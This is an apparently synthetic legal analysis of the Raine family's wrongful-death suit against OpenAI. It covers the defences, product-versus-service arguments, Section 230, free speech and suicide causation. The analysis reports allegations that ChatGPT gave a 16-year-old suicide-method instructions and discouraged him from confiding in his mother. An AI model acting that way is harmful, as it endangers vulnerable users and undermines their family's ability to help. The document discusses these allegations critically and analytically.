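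A minor's breach of terms may also matter little in a case about a defective product. California lets people under 18 make contracts and cancel most of them, before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, his heirs or personal representative can cancel for him. Adam's parents are suing partly as his successors, so they could try to cancel the whole agreement.

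Even a binding agreement would not defeat the product claims. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's strict liability for a defective product comes from tort law, not from its contract with the buyer. One purpose was to stop manufacturers from limiting their own responsibility by contract. The clause about relying on ChatGPT as a source of truth is mostly irrelevant, because it deals with wrong answers, while the parents object that the information on suicide methods was usable.

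OpenAI can reply that even if the terms don't work as a contract, they are evidence that it told users what ChatGPT was not for and that Adam's use was outside its intended purpose. The terms would still have served as a warning even if the agreement were cancelled. A 16-year-old can also be legally responsible for taking some care of himself, although courts generally judge him against others his age. On this view, the consent rule existed so that a parent could decide whether a child should use ChatGPT and supervise that use.

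The strength of that argument depends on what OpenAI did to enforce the rule. It sold Adam a subscription in January 2025, and his parents' lawyers say ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16. Parents could not link their accounts to a teenager's until September 2025. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Tuquero that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was overdue, because such systems had worked as early as 2023. The parents will presumably have to say under oath whether they knew about the account and approved of it. The consent argument fails if they did; otherwise, OpenAI will have to explain what, apart from a line in its terms, would have led a 16-year-old to ask for their permission.

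OpenAI's rules also weaken its claim that Adam's conduct was unforeseeable, since the company evidently anticipated self-harm and the bypassing of safeguards when it banned them.

### The defences pleaded

Lawyers put every available defence into an answer because a defendant who leaves one out may lose the right to use it. The defences therefore don't have to fit together, and OpenAI introduces its argument about misuse with the words "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". Press accounts of the filing describe these:

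- A general denial disputes everything the parents allege and leaves them to prove it.
- Lack of causation means that ChatGPT did not bring about Adam's death, which OpenAI says a "full reading of his chat history" shows.
- Misuse means that Adam used ChatGPT in ways that OpenAI had not authorised, intended or foreseen.
- Comparative fault would reduce any damages by the share of blame that belongs to Adam, for his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care".
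- The fault of others would assign part of the blame to people who, according to OpenAI, saw his distress and did not act.
- Limitation of liability relies on the clause in the terms under which Adam used ChatGPT at his own risk.
- Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, would bar the claims altogether if it applies to text that a chatbot generates.

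OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its defences of comparative fault and the fault of others are likely to be the most painful for the family, because OpenAI would be asking a jury to weigh Adam's conduct and perhaps that of his parents, teachers and friends. Companies' lawyers usually raise these defences in injury cases.

### The request for memorial records

OpenAI began gathering evidence about the people around Adam before it filed its answer. In September 2025 it asked his family for the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. The *Financial Times* saw the request and reported it the following month. According to Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, the document also asked for "all documents relating to memorial services or events" in Adam's honour, including videos, photographs and eulogies, and for invitation or attendance lists.

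Edelson called the requests "despicable" and accused the company of going after grieving parents. Much of the commentary was as hostile, but *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* (2025), published on the legal-profession website Above the Law, also gave a rationale for the requests. The parents allege that ChatGPT cut Adam off from his family and friends. To test that claim, a defendant has reason to look for the people who were close to him, and a list of mourners is a quick way to get their names.

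OpenAI's later filing suggests another use for the names. To prove that people ignored Adam's cries for help, the company would have to find those people, and some of them probably attended his memorial. The five-year list would cover teachers, coaches and anyone else who looked after him from about age 12, close to the age when he said his suicidal thoughts began. Evidence about his relationships could also affect damages, because a wrongful death claim compensates parents for losing their child's company.

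These reasons justify asking for names much better than they justify asking for footage and eulogies. A crowded memorial shows that many people cared about Adam, but he could still have felt alone in March. People speaking at a funeral choose their words for the family, so what they leave out proves nothing. Above the Law doubted that a memorial was a proper place to look for evidence, because there were other ways to find out how isolated Adam was and whether anyone could have intervened. OpenAI could have asked his parents for a list of his friends, or looked for names in the chats it already had.

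Pre-trial requests in California can cover much more than a jury will eventually see, so the breadth of this one doesn't make it improper, and a family can ask the judge to narrow it. The contrast between the request and OpenAI's description of its own conduct is harder to defend. In its November statement, the company promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect", and in December it added that it was "only seeking information that’s relevant to the case". It did not mention the memorial. OpenAI repeated its promise of care and respect in a later update, after the court had grouped the Raines' suit with others and lawyers had given notice of more suits.

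## What must the parents prove, and is ChatGPT a product?

The parents bring seven claims. Two of them, the wrongful death claim and the survival action, allow the parents to recover money only if they prove at least one of the other five. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would defeat both strict liability claims. Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the coordinated ChatGPT cases, has made no reported ruling on that question.

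### The seven claims

The last column gives the main facts that the parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, rely on for each claim.

| Claim | Against | What the parents must show | Facts offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability: design defect | All defendants | ChatGPT is a product with a defective design, and Adam used it in a foreseeable way | No automatic stop for talk of suicide; conflicting instructions to the model; features that encouraged dependence |
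| Strict liability: failure to warn | All defendants | ChatGPT had dangers that were known or knowable, that ordinary users would not expect, and that OpenAI did not adequately disclose | No warning about dependence, weakening safeguards or the risks to minors |
| Negligence: design | All defendants | OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care and designed ChatGPT less carefully than a reasonable company would have | Shortened testing; no hard stops, age verification or parental controls |
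| Negligence: failure to warn | All defendants | OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger, and a reasonable company would have warned people | Moderation flags; warnings from safety staff; promotion of ChatGPT as a safe homework tool |
| Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | The OpenAI companies only | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost Adam money | Alleged breaches of three other statutes; misleading safety claims; his subscription fees |
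| Wrongful death | All defendants | A wrongful act caused Adam's death, and his parents suffered a loss | The facts above; the loss of their son's company and support |
| Survival action | All defendants | Adam had claims of his own that outlived him | His distress, injuries and payments before he died |

For the first four claims, the parents must also show that OpenAI's failing was a substantial factor in causing the harm, which raises separate problems.

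The two design claims concern the same features of ChatGPT, but the jury judges the product under strict liability and its makers' conduct under negligence. A company that tested a chatbot as carefully as possible and still sold a dangerous one might win on negligence and lose on strict liability. OpenAI therefore has a lot to gain from removing the strict liability claims, since the thorough mental health testing it says it carried out would be a good defense against a claim of carelessness but a much weaker one against a claim that it sold a defective product.

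To prove negligence, the parents must first show that OpenAI owed their son a duty of care. California imposes no general duty to prevent another person's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to professional help. OpenAI can argue that it had even less of a duty than a pastor who knew the man. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son instructions and steered him away from his mother, which goes beyond a failure to rescue, and people do have a general duty not to injure others through carelessness. Their lawyers' argument that OpenAI should have built in "referrals to real help" is weaker because it is closer to the claim rejected in *Nally*.

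The lawyers' failure-to-warn argument is that a proper warning would have let the parents prevent or monitor Adam's use of ChatGPT and would have made Adam more sceptical. The argument about the parents is more plausible, if the warning had reached them. A notice on Adam's screen probably would not have reached them. The lawyers also argue that ChatGPT's crisis messages gave a false impression of safety while the conversation continued. That would make OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals evidence against it, but only Adam saw those messages, so they can't have reassured his parents.

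To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, the parents' lawyers quote Altman as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". This is poor evidence because Altman said it on a podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam died, and he was referring to the lack of legal confidentiality for chats with ChatGPT, unlike talks with a therapist. OpenAI's earlier written statement that users might form social relationships with the model is more useful to the parents.

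### The case against Altman

In California, a chief executive is liable for his company's wrongs only if he personally directs or takes part in them. The lawyers therefore rely on their allegation that Altman "personally accelerated" GPT-4o's launch. It is uncertain that the hurried launch led to Adam's death, so the claim against Altman looks weaker than the claim against the companies, which also covers what OpenAI did or failed to do in the eleven months after the launch.

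The family's side sees a parallel in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over the chatbot Character.AI. In a statement on the May 2025 ruling, the Tech Justice Law Project stressed that the judge had kept the company's co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in the case because of their personal involvement in the product. But by the group's own account, that part of the ruling concerned jurisdiction, or whether a Florida court had power over the two men. The Raines don't have that problem because Altman lives in California, and the ruling does little to show that a founder is liable.

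Altman's role could expose OpenAI to punitive damages even if he pays nothing himself. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it or approved it afterwards. Proof that Altman knowingly overruled his safety staff could meet that condition. The parents would also need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Their lawyers allege malice and oppression through "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

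### The statutes behind the UCL claim

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of some other law as an unlawful business practice. The most serious law the Raines' lawyers cite for this purpose is section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. They argue that any therapist or teacher who had written ChatGPT's messages would face prosecution. That may be true, but the statute requires a deliberate act. No employee is known to have read the messages at the time, so the parents would have to prove intent from OpenAI's design decisions, and even they say OpenAI made those decisions to keep people using ChatGPT rather than to encourage suicide.

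Other families use the same statute differently. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five wrongful death suits among the eight cases described in the request to group them. The four besides the Raines' all cite section 401(a) to support negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law counts as evidence of carelessness, and one also alleges manslaughter. The Raines' approach can achieve less, because private plaintiffs can get only refunds and court orders under the UCL, not damages.

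The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. California defines psychotherapy to include using psychological methods to change harmful feelings and behaviour, and ChatGPT's open questions and sympathetic tone resemble a therapist's. But a definition read broadly enough to cover ChatGPT might also cover a self-help app or an attentive friend.

The last statute the lawyers borrow is section 124260 of the Health and Safety Code, which they cite for the rule that a parent must be involved in a minor's counselling. It also lets many children aged 12 or over consent to counselling themselves, and a professional can leave the parents out if involving them would be inappropriate. A 16-year-old could therefore sometimes see a counsellor without his parents' knowledge, but only if a trained person decided to allow it.

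These allegations may also hurt the parents' main case. To fit the licensing laws, their lawyers write that ChatGPT provided "therapeutic services" and "de facto psychological services". Plaintiffs are free to argue in the alternative, but OpenAI could quote these phrases to support its position that ChatGPT is a service.

The lawyers base only part of their UCL claim on violations of other laws. They also call the business unfair, because its harm to teenagers outweighs its usefulness, and fraudulent, because OpenAI promoted safety features that it knew often failed. To sue under the UCL, a person must have lost money or property, and the lawyers cite Adam's monthly ChatGPT fee as that loss.

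### What the parents could recover

The parents do not specify an amount of damages. On the wrongful death claim, they seek compensation for the loss of Adam's love, companionship and moral support, for his funeral, and for the household help and financial support he might have given them. Under California law, a jury could not include compensation for the family's grief itself in that award.

The survival action covers Adam's own losses before he died, including his pain and distress. In California the right to compensation for pain used to end when the victim died, but a temporary exception that began in 2022 covers this suit because of when it was filed. The parents can seek punitive damages only through Adam's own claims. Under the UCL, they want court-ordered safeguards and a refund of his subscription fees.

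Adam's parents ask the court to hold the defendants jointly liable, which could make any one of them responsible for the whole award. Since 1986, however, a defendant in California has generally owed only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for lost companionship. OpenAI's argument that other people ignored Adam's distress could therefore reduce what the company pays even if it loses.

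### Two tests for a defective design

California has two tests for a design defect, and the parents need to satisfy only one. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the danger in the design outweighs the benefits. The parents' lawyers say GPT-4o is defective under both tests.

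One alleged defect is the lack of an automatic stop. As a safer alternative, the lawyers propose that ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide and close the chat.

On the consumer expectations test, the parents write that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him suicide instructions. Most jurors would surely agree, but that sentence combines several alleged defects, and ChatGPT's failure to end the conversation is only one of them. Many people would expect ChatGPT to respond to a suicidal user with a helpline number and kind words, and might be surprised if it ended the conversation. The test helps the parents more with their claim about the suicide instructions.

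OpenAI can also argue that the test doesn't apply. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but they need an expert to tell them how its frame should behave in a particular crash. How a language model should respond after thousands of messages may seem just as technical. The parents can reply that jurors don't need an expert to know that a chatbot should not help a child die. If Schulman lets the jury use this test, OpenAI can't defend the design by pointing to its benefits.

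The risk-benefit test comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which the same court listed factors for a jury to weigh: how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what its disadvantages would have been. Here the danger is death, but its likelihood is hard to estimate. The lawyers quote Altman's figure of about 1,500 people a week who probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He reached it by taking the number of suicides worldwide and assuming that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show whether the chatbot made anyone's death more likely.

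Software can easily close a chat, so an automatic stop is plainly feasible, and it would cost little. The parents' difficulty is that it also has disadvantages, mainly that it would cut off people who wanted to talk. Even the clinicians whose open letter the lawyers cite asked for a message rather than a closed chat. A jury could reasonably decide this example either way.

The parents could make a stronger argument from one of the court orders they request, which would require ChatGPT to refuse questions about suicide methods in a way users cannot get around. Probably no language model can meet that standard perfectly, but a jury only has to compare the actual design with a better one. Such a refusal would have few disadvantages, but it would have prevented only some of the replies. It would have applied to the 21 March exchange about a fictional character, but not to ChatGPT's 27 March reply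 about being the first place where someone saw Adam. The parents need another alternative design for that reply, such as a model trained to send a suicidal teenager to someone nearby.

*Barker* also helps the parents because, once plaintiffs show that a design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To justify keeping Adam in the conversation, OpenAI would need evidence that such conversations had helped other people.

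Some lawyers doubt that either test suits a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no particular line of programming produces a particular reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that generative AI systems are "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". This makes it difficult to explain why ChatGPT produced one word rather than another, but the parents don't have to explain that. Engineers can change a design decision, such as switching memory on by default, and test the effect.

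### Product or service?

Strict product liability applies to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review. The proceeding's title, ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal still described that question as central to the litigation.

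Schulman must follow the California Supreme Court, the published decisions of the state's Court of Appeal and, on federal law, the US Supreme Court. Rulings by other trial judges and lower federal courts do not bind him, though he may find them persuasive. A San Diego judge noted in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* that a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value" (McLaughlin, 2023). None of the following decisions binds Schulman.

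| Case | Court | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (March 2023) | California trial court | Facebook is more like a service; the judge dismissed a negligent design claim |
| Social media cases (October 2023) | Los Angeles trial court | The judge rejected the product liability claims but let negligence proceed |
| Social media cases (2023) | Federal trial court, Northern California | The judge asked of each disputed feature whether it is a product |
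| *Argast v. Uber* (November 2023, tentative) | San Diego trial court | Alleging that an app is a product is enough at the start of a case |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025) | Federal trial court, Florida | The chatbot is a product for claims about its design |

The case for calling ChatGPT a service is fairly strong. Adam paid a monthly fee for something that ran on OpenAI's computers and that OpenAI could change overnight. His parents' lawyers refer to the "ChatGPT Plus subscription service". They also allege, in a standard phrase from product cases, that GPT-4o was defective when it left the defendants' "exclusive control". But GPT-4o, unlike a power drill, never left OpenAI's control. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, says that courts have typically treated software as a service and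 that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

ChatGPT's answers to Adam were also information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. OpenAI can compare a harmful answer from ChatGPT to a harmful passage in a book.

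The parents can reply that people normally buy a service for someone's skill and judgement, and nobody at OpenAI exercised any judgement about Adam. He got the same mass-produced model as hundreds of millions of other people. He couldn't inspect it, and OpenAI was far better able to find its faults and bear their cost. The California Supreme Court gave much the same reasons for creating strict liability in *Greenman*. OpenAI's continuing control could also count against it. Unlike a drill maker, which can't repair a drill it sold last year, OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT at any time.

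Schulman might also decide feature by feature whether ChatGPT is a product, as the federal judge in California did. Age checks and the memory setting look like parts of a product, while ChatGPT's sentence about Adam's brother looks like expression. In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

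That distinction is awkward for the Raines because their strongest evidence is what ChatGPT wrote to Adam. They would have to show that its replies resulted from design decisions, such as how OpenAI trained the model to respond to distress. The distinction also works less well for a chatbot than for a social network. Meta can redesign Instagram's feed without changing anyone's posts, but almost any change to a language model changes what it writes.

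A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would not by itself end the Raines' case, because negligence does not require a product, although National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls the service argument "dispositive" if a court accepts it. Their third claim could still be at risk, because it has almost the same name as the negligent-design claim that the judge dismissed in *Jacobs*. After such a ruling, they would probably have to restate it as ordinary carelessness in running a service, as the plaintiffs in Los Angeles were able to do.

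At this stage the parents have a reasonable chance of keeping their strict liability claims, since the judge must assume that the facts they allege are true. A California appeals court will have to settle the question. Until then, judges may disagree, even within one city. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar case in state court.

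### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider." The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company therefore loses the protection for material it helps create.

Text written by OpenAI's own model fits the statute poorly. ChatGPT, not Adam or another user, wrote the reply of 27 March about being seen. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to Adam's prompts. That argument has some force when a reply closely repeats a web page, but very little when the model writes new sentences for one reader, because being responsible for the text even "in part" is enough to lose the protection. At a US Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice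 Neil Gorsuch suggested that poetry or polemics generated by AI would not be protected, though remarks at a hearing are not binding.

In the social media cases, the plaintiffs had a harder job because much of the harmful material came from other users. They focused on design features instead, with some success. *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024) records that the Los Angeles judge let the negligence claim proceed despite Section 230. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial.

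Those rulings may not last. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, wrote that he "vigorously" disagreed with the 2023 decisions in both the state and the federal litigation, and wondered whether they would survive appeal. Even if they did not, the Raines could still argue that OpenAI's model wrote the words. National Law Review's commentary on the "AI reckoning" describes the Section 230 defence as highly unlikely to succeed because the plaintiffs focus on design, but authorship is the better reason. *Garcia* offers no guidance on this point because Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

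A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still satisfy the ordinary rules of injury law. Mondaq cites a federal court in New York that dismissed addiction claims in December 2025 because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. Such a rule would not stop the Raines, whose son died, but it could matter to people elsewhere who say a chatbot harmed only their mental health.

### The First Amendment

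The First Amendment limits the power of courts, as well as legislatures, to penalise speech. In *Garcia*, which Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, Character.AI argued that the amendment gives its users a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Judge Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

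Conway declined to decide the question at that early stage, but some accounts make her ruling sound more final. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, for instance, presents the question as decided. Conway denied the company permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025, and because the case later settled, no higher court reviewed her ruling.

The argument for protection is that people use ChatGPT to learn and to discuss ideas. If its output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots from criticising it. The argument against is that speech normally expresses something a person means, and nobody at OpenAI meant, or even knew of, the sentences that Adam read. OpenAI could answer that it shaped the model's manner and values through training and the Model Spec, much as an editor shapes a magazine. But the more it claims to have shaped the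 output, the harder it becomes to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided the information.

The parents could win even if the output is speech. Two California precedents that do bind Schulman reached opposite results. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the family of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. The Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment barred the suit because the songs were not aimed at producing an immediate suicide. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), teenage listeners racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey in a radio station's contest forced another driver off the road, killing him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station, reasoning that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury just because words caused it.

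Adam's case seems closer to *Weirum* than to *McCollum*. Osbourne recorded his songs for the public and knew nothing about the listener who died. ChatGPT was replying to one boy who had described his plans and sent a photograph of his preparations. *McCollum* would help OpenAI most with the earlier chats about nihilism or a sad novel, because a ruling against OpenAI over those chats could make any company wary of letting a chatbot discuss dark subjects with anyone.

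The UCL claim also has a free speech problem, because section 401(a) covers encouragement and advice. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. That decision does not bind California courts. If Schulman followed it anyway, the parents would do better to rely on ChatGPT's practical help than on its praise.

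Federal judges in Florida may rule on the issue again in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling for OpenAI on foreseeability would do limited harm to the Raines' case, because Adam was himself the person in danger and had told ChatGPT what he intended to do.

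## Can a court find that ChatGPT caused a suicide?

A court can find that ChatGPT caused a suicide under California law. Even if ChatGPT was defective, Adam's parents must show that the defect probably contributed to his death. They must also overcome an old objection that a person who takes his own life is the legal cause of his death, whatever anyone else did. California courts have largely abandoned that view where the defendant should have foreseen the danger. Proving that the defect contributed is likely to be harder for the parents, because nobody can know for certain what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

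### What counts as a cause

*CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would see as having contributed to the harm. It must be more than "remote or trivial" but need not be the only cause. Conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. The usual civil standard of proof applies, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

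"Conduct" here means the careless act or the defect itself. Jurors would therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if Adam had used a ChatGPT without that fault, rather than if he had never used ChatGPT. The faultless version might, for example, have kept refusing questions about suicide methods. In *Soule*, the car-crash case, the California Supreme Court held that General Motors was entitled to a jury instruction on its theory that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles anyway. OpenAI will presumably want a similar instruction about Adam's illness.

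The test favors the parents when a death has more than one cause. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a careless defendant can't escape responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. If OpenAI was careless and ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, OpenAI would be liable even if depression was the main cause. A defendant also can't escape liability because a healthier person would not have been harmed.

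A judge can decide causation without the jury if only one answer is reasonable. That happened in *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), where a family sued Apple after a driver using FaceTime hit their car and killed their five-year-old daughter. They argued that Apple should have made the iPhone lock the app at driving speed, but the Court of Appeal found the link between the phone's design and the crash too remote. OpenAI can cite the case against the claim that ChatGPT should have had an automatic stop. The comparison works less well for claims about what ChatGPT wrote, because FaceTime only carried the driver's call.

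### Suicide as a break in the chain

American courts long held that a suicide broke the chain of causation, so a person who had driven someone to suicide was not liable to the family. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), Justice Duniway connected this rule with English common law, under which suicide was a felony and the Crown took the dead person's goods. Suicide has never been a crime in California, so his court felt free to reconsider the rule.

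The widow and children of Justin Tate said he killed himself because the defendants had threatened and accused him to humiliate him in front of friends and business associates. The Court of Appeal let the family revise its complaint and set out two rules. Someone who intends to cause serious distress is liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if the suicide was not foreseeable. Someone who is only negligent is liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person could still have decided against it, the suicide is an independent act and the negligent defendant is not liable.

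The rule on intentional harm probably won't help the Raines. Their side alleges "intentional misconduct" because OpenAI loosened its rules to keep people using ChatGPT, but Duniway excluded deliberate acts that were not meant to injure anyone. The negligence rule, taken alone, favours OpenAI, because Adam planned his death over weeks and told ChatGPT on 10 March that he had often made preparations and stopped. His parents could reply that he died more than three months before the date he had given, which suggests he had less control than his planning implies.

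They may not need that argument. The *Tate* court left open whether a negligent defendant could be liable for a voluntary suicide that was foreseeable, and later courts have held that one can be. *Lucas v. City of Long Beach* (1976) concerned a 17-year-old who killed himself in a police cell. An officer was supposed to check on him every hour but had not done so for nearly three hours. The jury found that this negligence contributed to the death but that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the suicide, and the Court of Appeal ruled that the suicide, not the negligence, was the legal cause of death. It recognised an exception where the defendant could have foreseen the suicide, or where failing to foresee it was part of his negligence. The court also rejected the jury's finding that the boy hadn't understood the consequences of his act, so Adam's age alone is unlikely to make his suicide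 involuntary.

The most useful precedent for the parents is the California Court of Appeal's *Green v. Healthcare Services, Inc* (2021). Jeffrey Green, aged 33, was in an unlocked drug treatment centre when he gave a staff member a note asking her, if he left, to tell the police he was suicidal. She assessed him for an hour and concluded that he wasn't suicidal, and her supervisor ordered a check every 30 minutes. He killed himself about an hour after the assessment ended. The centre wanted the jury to consider whether his suicide had broken the chain of causation, but the trial judge refused. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge, reasoning that a foreseeable suicide can't excuse a defendant who negligently failed to guard against it. It treated Green's own part in his death as a matter for dividing the blame.

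If the Raines show that OpenAI should have guarded against suicide by users like Adam, *Green* is a good answer to the argument that his own decision ended the company's responsibility. *Green* is a published appellate opinion, so Schulman has to follow it where it applies.

### Did OpenAI have to guard against it?

Despite *Green*, OpenAI can argue that Adam's parents must prove it had a special relationship with him. The treatment centre in *Green*, which had taken Green into its care, didn't make this argument against his mother until after it had lost, and the court held that this was too late. OpenAI can make the argument from the start and cite *Nally* in support.

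In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, 24-year-old Kenneth Nally took an overdose and told two pastors in hospital that he was sorry he had survived. They told no one else. Chief Justice Lucas (1988) called the connection between the church's conduct and Nally's later suicide "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally after the overdose, and the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of the visits. His parents had rejected advice to commit him to a psychiatric hospital. The court also held that knowing of a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. OpenAI can quote that holding against any argument based only on what Adam told ChatGPT.

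The facts of the two cases differ sharply, though. The pastors sent Nally to doctors, while ChatGPT told Adam it was wise not to open up to his mother. Nally's parents knew he was suicidal, but the Raines say they didn't know Adam was. Lucas also worried about discouraging voluntary and religious counselling, a concern that hardly applies to a paid subscription. In a separate opinion in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, Justice Kaufman read the majority as suggesting that a counsellor who claims to be competent to treat suicidal people owes them a duty. That would help the Raines if OpenAI had made such a claim for ChatGPT, but it sold the product as a general assistant.

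The court decided *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), the Ozzy Osbourne case, on duty as well as free speech. Justice Croskey found that the listener's suicide was not a foreseeable result of songs recorded years earlier, because there was "no dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. ChatGPT, by contrast, interacted with Adam thousands of times. But OpenAI can cite another part of the opinion, where Croskey required a very high degree of foreseeability before imposing a duty that would restrict expression for everybody to protect troubled people.

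Much depends on what OpenAI had to foresee. If it had to foresee Adam's death in particular, the parents need evidence that someone at the company knew about him, or at least that one of its systems had flagged him. They need much less if OpenAI only had to foresee that some suicidal teenagers would talk to ChatGPT night after night. Product cases usually apply this broader standard. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a maker is liable when a defect causes injury during "reasonably foreseeable" use. OpenAI's crisis training for ChatGPT counts against the company because it suggests that OpenAI expected suicidal users.

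### Misuse and shared blame

Misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the harm. Both conditions look hard for OpenAI to prove, given the ChatGPT replies that the parents quote. Misuse can still reduce the damages OpenAI pays. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), a jury can assign a user part of the responsibility if his careless use of a product was a substantial factor in the harm.

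A jury could therefore assign part of the blame to Adam. In *Green*, the jurors put 65% on the treatment centre and 35% on the man who died, and set the damages at $3.9 million. Green was an adult, but jurors would compare Adam with a careful teenager of his age. One objection to blaming Adam at all comes from Duniway, who thought it "anomalous" to find a person careless for an involuntary act that the defendant's wrong had caused. When he wrote, any carelessness by the victim could defeat a claim entirely, so a court today may be less troubled by a partial reduction.

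Any fault by his parents could also reduce their damages, because they are plaintiffs themselves. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) lets a jury reduce a plaintiff's damages by that plaintiff's share of responsibility. Under the council's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017), jurors can also count the fault of people nobody has sued, such as a teacher or a friend. If a jury valued the loss of Adam's companionship at $10 million and assigned 60% of the fault to OpenAI, 15% to Adam, 15% to his parents and 10% to others, OpenAI would owe $6 million.

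OpenAI would need evidence that the family missed something a reasonable family would have acted on. Edelson PC quotes one message that might help OpenAI, in which Adam wrote that he had deleted all his social media and put his clothes out to sell. Relatives could have noticed both, and counsellors treat giving up possessions as a warning sign, but teenagers also do these things for ordinary reasons. OpenAI would also have trouble blaming the parents for missing signs that ChatGPT helped hide, such as the mark on Adam's neck.

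### What would have happened otherwise?

The parents must show that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. OpenAI needs only to keep that probability at or below 50 percent, which it can do by pointing to his long history and his other sources of information.

Suppose first that ChatGPT had refused every question about methods. According to the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, Adam's attempt on 22 March came within hours of ChatGPT's instructions and followed them closely. That is good evidence that the instructions shaped this attempt, but weaker evidence about his death almost three weeks later, because by then he had been thinking about methods for months and may, as OpenAI argues, have learned the same facts elsewhere. A refusal on 11 April could still have mattered, since he was asking whether his preparations would work and, by his own account, had often stopped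 before.

The effect of ending the chat is harder to assess. It would have removed the encouragement along with the information, and Adam might then have turned to his brother or his mother, or to a suicide website. He had come to treat ChatGPT as his main support, so losing it abruptly in the middle of the night could have made things worse. The parents would need an expert to explain why ending the chat would probably have helped him.

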